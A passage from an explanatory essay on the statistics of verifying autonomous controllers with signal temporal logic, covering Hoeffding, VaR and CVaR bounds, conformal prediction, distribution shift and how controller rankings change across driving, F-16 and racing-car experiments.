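Lindemann and colleagues also clipped every score to between −1.25 and 2.25. A car that drifts 1.25 m out of its lane gets the same score as one that ends up 20 m away, so the scores don't show how severe the worst crashes were. Clipping certainly affects the weaker imitation learner, whose worst 15% of runs all score −1.25. Judging by the confidence bounds, it probably didn't affect the two better controllers in the first task.

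### How far 1,000 runs pin down each number

A sample average differs from the true average by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference using only the range of the scores. If every score lies between *a* and *b*, then with probability at least 1 − η the true average is within

(b − a) · √(ln(2/η)/(2N))

of the average over N runs. Lindemann and colleagues use η = 0.01, which gives 3.5 × 0.051 = 0.18 for 1,000 runs. The imitation learner's expected robustness in the first task is therefore between 0.25 and 0.61, and the barrier controller's is between 0.38 and 0.74.

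These intervals overlap, so by this test the barrier controller's lead is not certain. Separating them would take about 8,100 runs per controller if the averages stayed the same. But the overlap is due more to Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for scores spread as widely as the range permits, than to the closeness of the controllers' averages. Real scores are usually much more concentrated. If both controllers had a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap of 0.13 would be more than five times its standard error.

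A confidence interval for VaR requires no assumption about the range of scores. With probability at least 1 − η, the share of the N sampled runs that score below *x* is within √(ln(2/η)/(2N)) of the true probability for every threshold *x* at once. For 1,000 runs and η = 0.01, this bound is 5.1 percentage points. The true VaR at α = 15% then lies between the sample's quantiles at about 9.9% and 20.1%, which are the 99th-worst and 202nd-worst runs. These runs scored 0.168 and 0.258 for the imitation learner, and −0.135 and 0.125 for the barrier controller. The intervals don't overlap, so 1,000 runs are enough to rank the two controllers by VaR.

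At α = 5%, the method gives no finite lower bound, because subtracting 5.1 points from 5% leaves a negative share that matches no run. The formula needs about 1,060 runs to give one. Lindemann and colleagues nevertheless print finite values, which appear to come from the worst run in each sample. In the third task, for example, the barrier controller failed twice in 1,000 runs and its printed bound is negative (−0.063), so that number must come from one of the two failures.

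If this reading is right, the imitation learner's worst run in the first task scored −0.46 and the barrier controller's scored −1.125, so neither reached the clipping limit of −1.25.

Larger samples help, but a bound on a small tail still depends on very few runs. In their earlier study of the delivery robot, Lindemann and colleagues used 6,500 runs and η = 0.001, and their lower bound at α = 2.5% is the value from the sixth-worst run.

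### Why the CVaR bounds are so wide

For CVaR, Lindemann and colleagues use a published inequality that places the true value between

estimate − (b − a) · √(5 · ln(3/η)/(αN)) and estimate + (b − a) · √(11 · ln(3/η)/(αN))

Because α is in the denominator, the interval is wider for smaller tails. With α = 15%, only 150 of the 1,000 runs belong to the tail, and the estimate lies 1.53 above the lower bound and 2.26 below the upper bound. The published bounds for the imitation learner are −1.44 and 2.35, so its estimate is 0.09. The same calculation gives −0.29 for the barrier controller.

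The imitation learner's interval is wider than the range of clipped scores, so it doesn't rule out any score. Distinguishing the two controllers this way would take about 98,000 runs of each. Lindemann and colleagues drop CVaR for the other four tasks.

A better inequality narrows the gap considerably. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use one that amounts to a pessimistic rewrite of the sample. It supposes that a share ε = √(ln(1/η)/(2N)) of all runs scored the lowest possible value, *a*, and fills the rest of the tail with the worst runs actually observed:

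CVaR ≥ (ε · a + (α − ε) · average of the worst share α − ε)/α

For the imitation learner, ε is 4.8%. The published figures don't include every score, but they place this bound between −0.39 and −0.36, compared with −1.44 before. This is still below the barrier controller's estimate of −0.29, so it remains unclear which controller has the higher true CVaR.

The bound depends heavily on the floor *a*. If the score could fall to −20 instead of −1.25, the same 4.8% of hypothetical failures would lower the bound to about −6.4. Without a floor, no finite sample can rule out a rare failure severe enough to drastically lower the tail average or the expected robustness.

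These confidence levels also apply to each interval separately. Four controllers and five tasks give 20 averages, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses its true average could be as high as 20%.

### Counting failures

Satisfaction probability is easier to estimate because each run contributes only a 0 or a 1. Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 1 gives a satisfaction probability of at least 92.4% for the imitation learner and at most 91.4% for the barrier controller, both at 99% confidence. These bounds separate the two controllers' success rates, although the same inequality can't separate their average robustness.

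Exact binomial confidence intervals are better still. At 95% confidence, 25 failures in 1,000 runs imply a true failure probability between about 1.6% and 3.7%, and 137 failures imply one between about 11.6% and 16.0%.

The exact calculation matters most when no run fails, as with the barrier controller after the first 10 seconds. If the true failure probability is *v*, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − v)ᴺ. Values of *v* that make this less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result. Solving (1 − v)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

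v = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For the same 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a failure probability of 3.9%, which is 13 times as high.

Based on the table, the four-legged robot that completed a task 50 times out of 50 could still fail on one attempt in 17. The simulated systems in the same study passed all 10,000 runs, more than the roughly 3,000 failure-free runs needed to support their risk budget of 0.001.

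### Bounding the next run with conformal prediction

A designer may care more about the next run than about the long-run average. Conformal prediction gives a bound for a single new run without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply it to a run that is already under way. A model predicts the rest of the run, and from this they compute a predicted robustness. To find out how far such predictions can be trusted, they take K earlier runs and compute the error of each, meaning its predicted robustness minus its true robustness. They sort these errors and pick the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it C. Then the new run satisfies

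ρ ≥ predicted ρ − C, with probability at least 1 − δ

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 errors, so it ranks at or below the chosen position with probability at least 1 − δ. If the predicted robustness exceeds C, the run will satisfy the task with at least that probability. A poor prediction model makes C large, which makes the bound less useful but still valid.

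The method needs only 19 runs when δ = 0.05, and C is then the largest of the 19 errors. The VaR bound above couldn't reach the 5% level with 1,000 runs. But the VaR bound holds with 99% confidence for the sample the designer has, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the samples the designer might have drawn. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that more than a tenth of new runs will have errors larger than C. More calibration runs make this less likely.

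The probability also doesn't apply to each situation separately. Suppose a bound fails on 5% of all drives, and half of those failures come from the 10% of drives in rain. The bound then fails on a quarter of rainy drives, even though the overall 95% guarantee is still correct.

### A shield for an F-16

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) build conformal prediction into a controller. A network trained with PPO sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a target airspeed. The speed must stay within a given percentage of the target during the last seconds of each one-minute run. The training reward penalizes speed errors and sudden throttle changes but doesn't include the STL score.

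Beirami and Islam compare the network alone with two shields that can change its commands. The first is a simple rule that limits how fast the throttle may move. They call it an STL shield, although the rule as described never evaluates the STL formula. The second predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula and uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the prediction. It repeats the prediction over six steps and searches for a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case robustness positive. If none exists, it picks the setting with the largest margin.

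The network was trained once, under normal conditions, and tested at four levels of stress. The higher levels add sensor noise, delays and limits on the throttle, and the highest also changes the aerodynamic model and the target speed partway through. Each cell gives the share of 20 runs that satisfied the task, followed by the average robustness.

| Stress (allowed error) | Network alone | Throttle rule | Conformal shield |
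|---|---|---|---|
| None (5%) | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 |
| Mild (4%) | 100%, 0.030 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.032 |
| Moderate (3%) | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
| Strong (2%) | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

Under strong stress, the two shields have the same average score, but one satisfies the task on 15 of the 20 runs and the other on 19. Beirami and Islam explain that the conformal shield prevents more of the negative scores, which the average alone doesn't show.

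That explanation is sound in principle, but the numbers for the throttle rule can't be right. Robustness can't exceed the allowed error, which is 0.02 in this row. With 75% of runs satisfied, the average is at most 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015, even if every success has zero error and every failure barely exceeds the limit. The reported average is 0.017, so either one of the two figures is wrong or the average doesn't use the stated formula. The recovery task in CARLA is better evidence for the same point.

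With 20 runs per cell, the evidence that the conformal shield beats the other shield is also weak. If the two were equally good, their six failures would split 5 to 1 or better in the conformal shield's favour about 9% of the time. The evidence that the conformal shield beats the unshielded network is much stronger, since a split of 8 failures to 1 or better would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

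The averages fall mostly because the task gets stricter. Without stress, the network's robustness averages 0.044 when the allowed error is 0.05. Scored against an allowed error of 0.02, the same runs would average between 0.014 and 0.02. The total drop is 0.038, from 0.044 to 0.006, so the added stress accounts for only 0.008 to 0.014 of it.

Beirami and Islam set δ = 0.30, so the formal guarantee is only that the conformal interval around each one-step prediction contains the true airspeed 70% of the time. That coverage doesn't give a satisfaction probability for the whole run, and the calibration data came from normal conditions. The conformal bound therefore doesn't explain the 95% success rate under strong stress, which is an experimental result.

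Researchers who learn STL formulas from data face a similar reporting problem. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) fits formulas that distinguish classes of signals and reports the average robustness together with two satisfaction rates. The goal is a tight fit with a small positive margin. A falling average could mean a tighter fit, but it could also mean that more signals violate the formula, so the paper warns against reading the average alone.

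### When conditions change after testing

All these bounds assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. A real car has different tyres from the simulated one, and its sensors fail in different ways.

Cleaveland and colleagues measure the change by how far it moves each run, comparing the tested system with a changed one that receives the same random inputs. If the two paths are never more than Δ apart, and each predicate measures a true distance, the robustness of a run falls by at most Δ, and so do the average, VaR and CVaR. If one controller leads another by at least 2Δ on any of these measures, it stays ahead on that measure after the change.

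Satisfaction probability, by contrast, is only guaranteed to be at least P(ρ > Δ) after the change, where P(ρ > Δ) is the share of tested runs with a margin above Δ. Policy C drives with a margin of one centimetre, so a 2 cm shift could lower its satisfaction probability from 99.5% to zero. The imitation learner in CARLA has larger margins, but about a tenth of its runs had a margin below 17 cm. A shift of that size could lower its satisfaction rate from 97.5% to about 90%.

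Another way is to limit how much the probabilities change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If it is at most ε, a satisfaction probability changes by at most ε, the average of scores between *a* and *b* by at most ε(b − a), and CVaR by at most ε(b − a)/α. With ε = 0.05 and the clipped scores from CARLA, the limits are 5 percentage points for satisfaction, 0.175 for the average and 1.17 for CVaR at α = 15%. VaR at level α stays at least as high as the tested VaR at level α − ε, which may be far lower than the tested VaR at level α if the tail is long.

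Zhao and colleagues use this idea to repair conformal prediction. With total variation, they aim for a success rate of 1 − δ + ε on the calibration data, so that losing ε still leaves 1 − δ. They test this on an F-16 that must stay above 60 feet. The calibration runs have noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet, and the test runs have 3.5 feet. The target is 80%, and they estimate ε at 0.142, so the corrected method calibrates to about 94%. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, only the corrected method achieved the target.

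The correction fails if ε is as large as δ, because no calibration level is then high enough. For 99% reliability, the shift must be less than 0.01. Estimating ε also requires data from the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues note that ε is often unknown in practice and is used to set how cautious the method should be.

### Rankings that change with the sensor

Cleaveland and colleagues tested six neural controllers for a small racing car that must take a right-hand turn without hitting the walls. The controllers learned in a simulator with a nearly ideal laser distance sensor. Real sensors sometimes miss reflective surfaces and report distances that are far too long, so the researchers added two sensor models, one that drops five random rays on each run and one that a neural network learned from real recordings. They ran every controller 50,000 times with each sensor.

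| Controller | VaR at α = 10%, training sensor | Dropped rays | Learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 |
| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 |

Controller 1 is narrowly the best with the training sensor but the worst with the learned one, while Controller 6 moves from fifth to first. With 50,000 runs, sampling error is too small to explain these changes; the original test was precise but used the wrong conditions.

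Testing with the dropped rays was more informative, and CVaR predicted the final ranking better than VaR. Controller 4 has the best VaR with dropped rays but the third-best CVaR, because its worst runs are bad. With the learned sensor, it falls to fourth place on both measures. Controllers 6 and 5, which have the two best CVaRs with dropped rays, also take the first two places with the learned sensor.

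The 2Δ rule doesn't help rank these controllers, because the paths with dropped rays and the paths with the learned sensor differ by up to 2.6 to 2.9 m, while the controllers' VaRs differ by at most 0.14 m. A steering error early in the turn can put the car in a very different place a few seconds later, even if both runs are equally safe.

The learned sensor is an approximation. For all six controllers, it produces steering commands closer to those from real recordings than the other two models do, though the match is still poor for controller 5. The researchers didn't rank the controllers by driving the real car.

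Rankings were more consistent in a second experiment, where an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must return within a set time whenever it gets too close or too far away. Cleaveland and colleagues ran four controllers 5,000 times each in a simplified model and 300 times each in a detailed physics simulator. The CVaR ranking was the same in both, and the VaR ranking differed only in the order of the top two controllers, which were almost equal.

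The values themselves changed much more. One controller's VaR fell from 8.3 to 6.0 in the detailed simulator, while its CVaR fell from 5.3 to −8.8. Some of the CVaR drop may come from the smaller sample, because the published figures are confidence bounds and a CVaR bound from 300 runs is very conservative.
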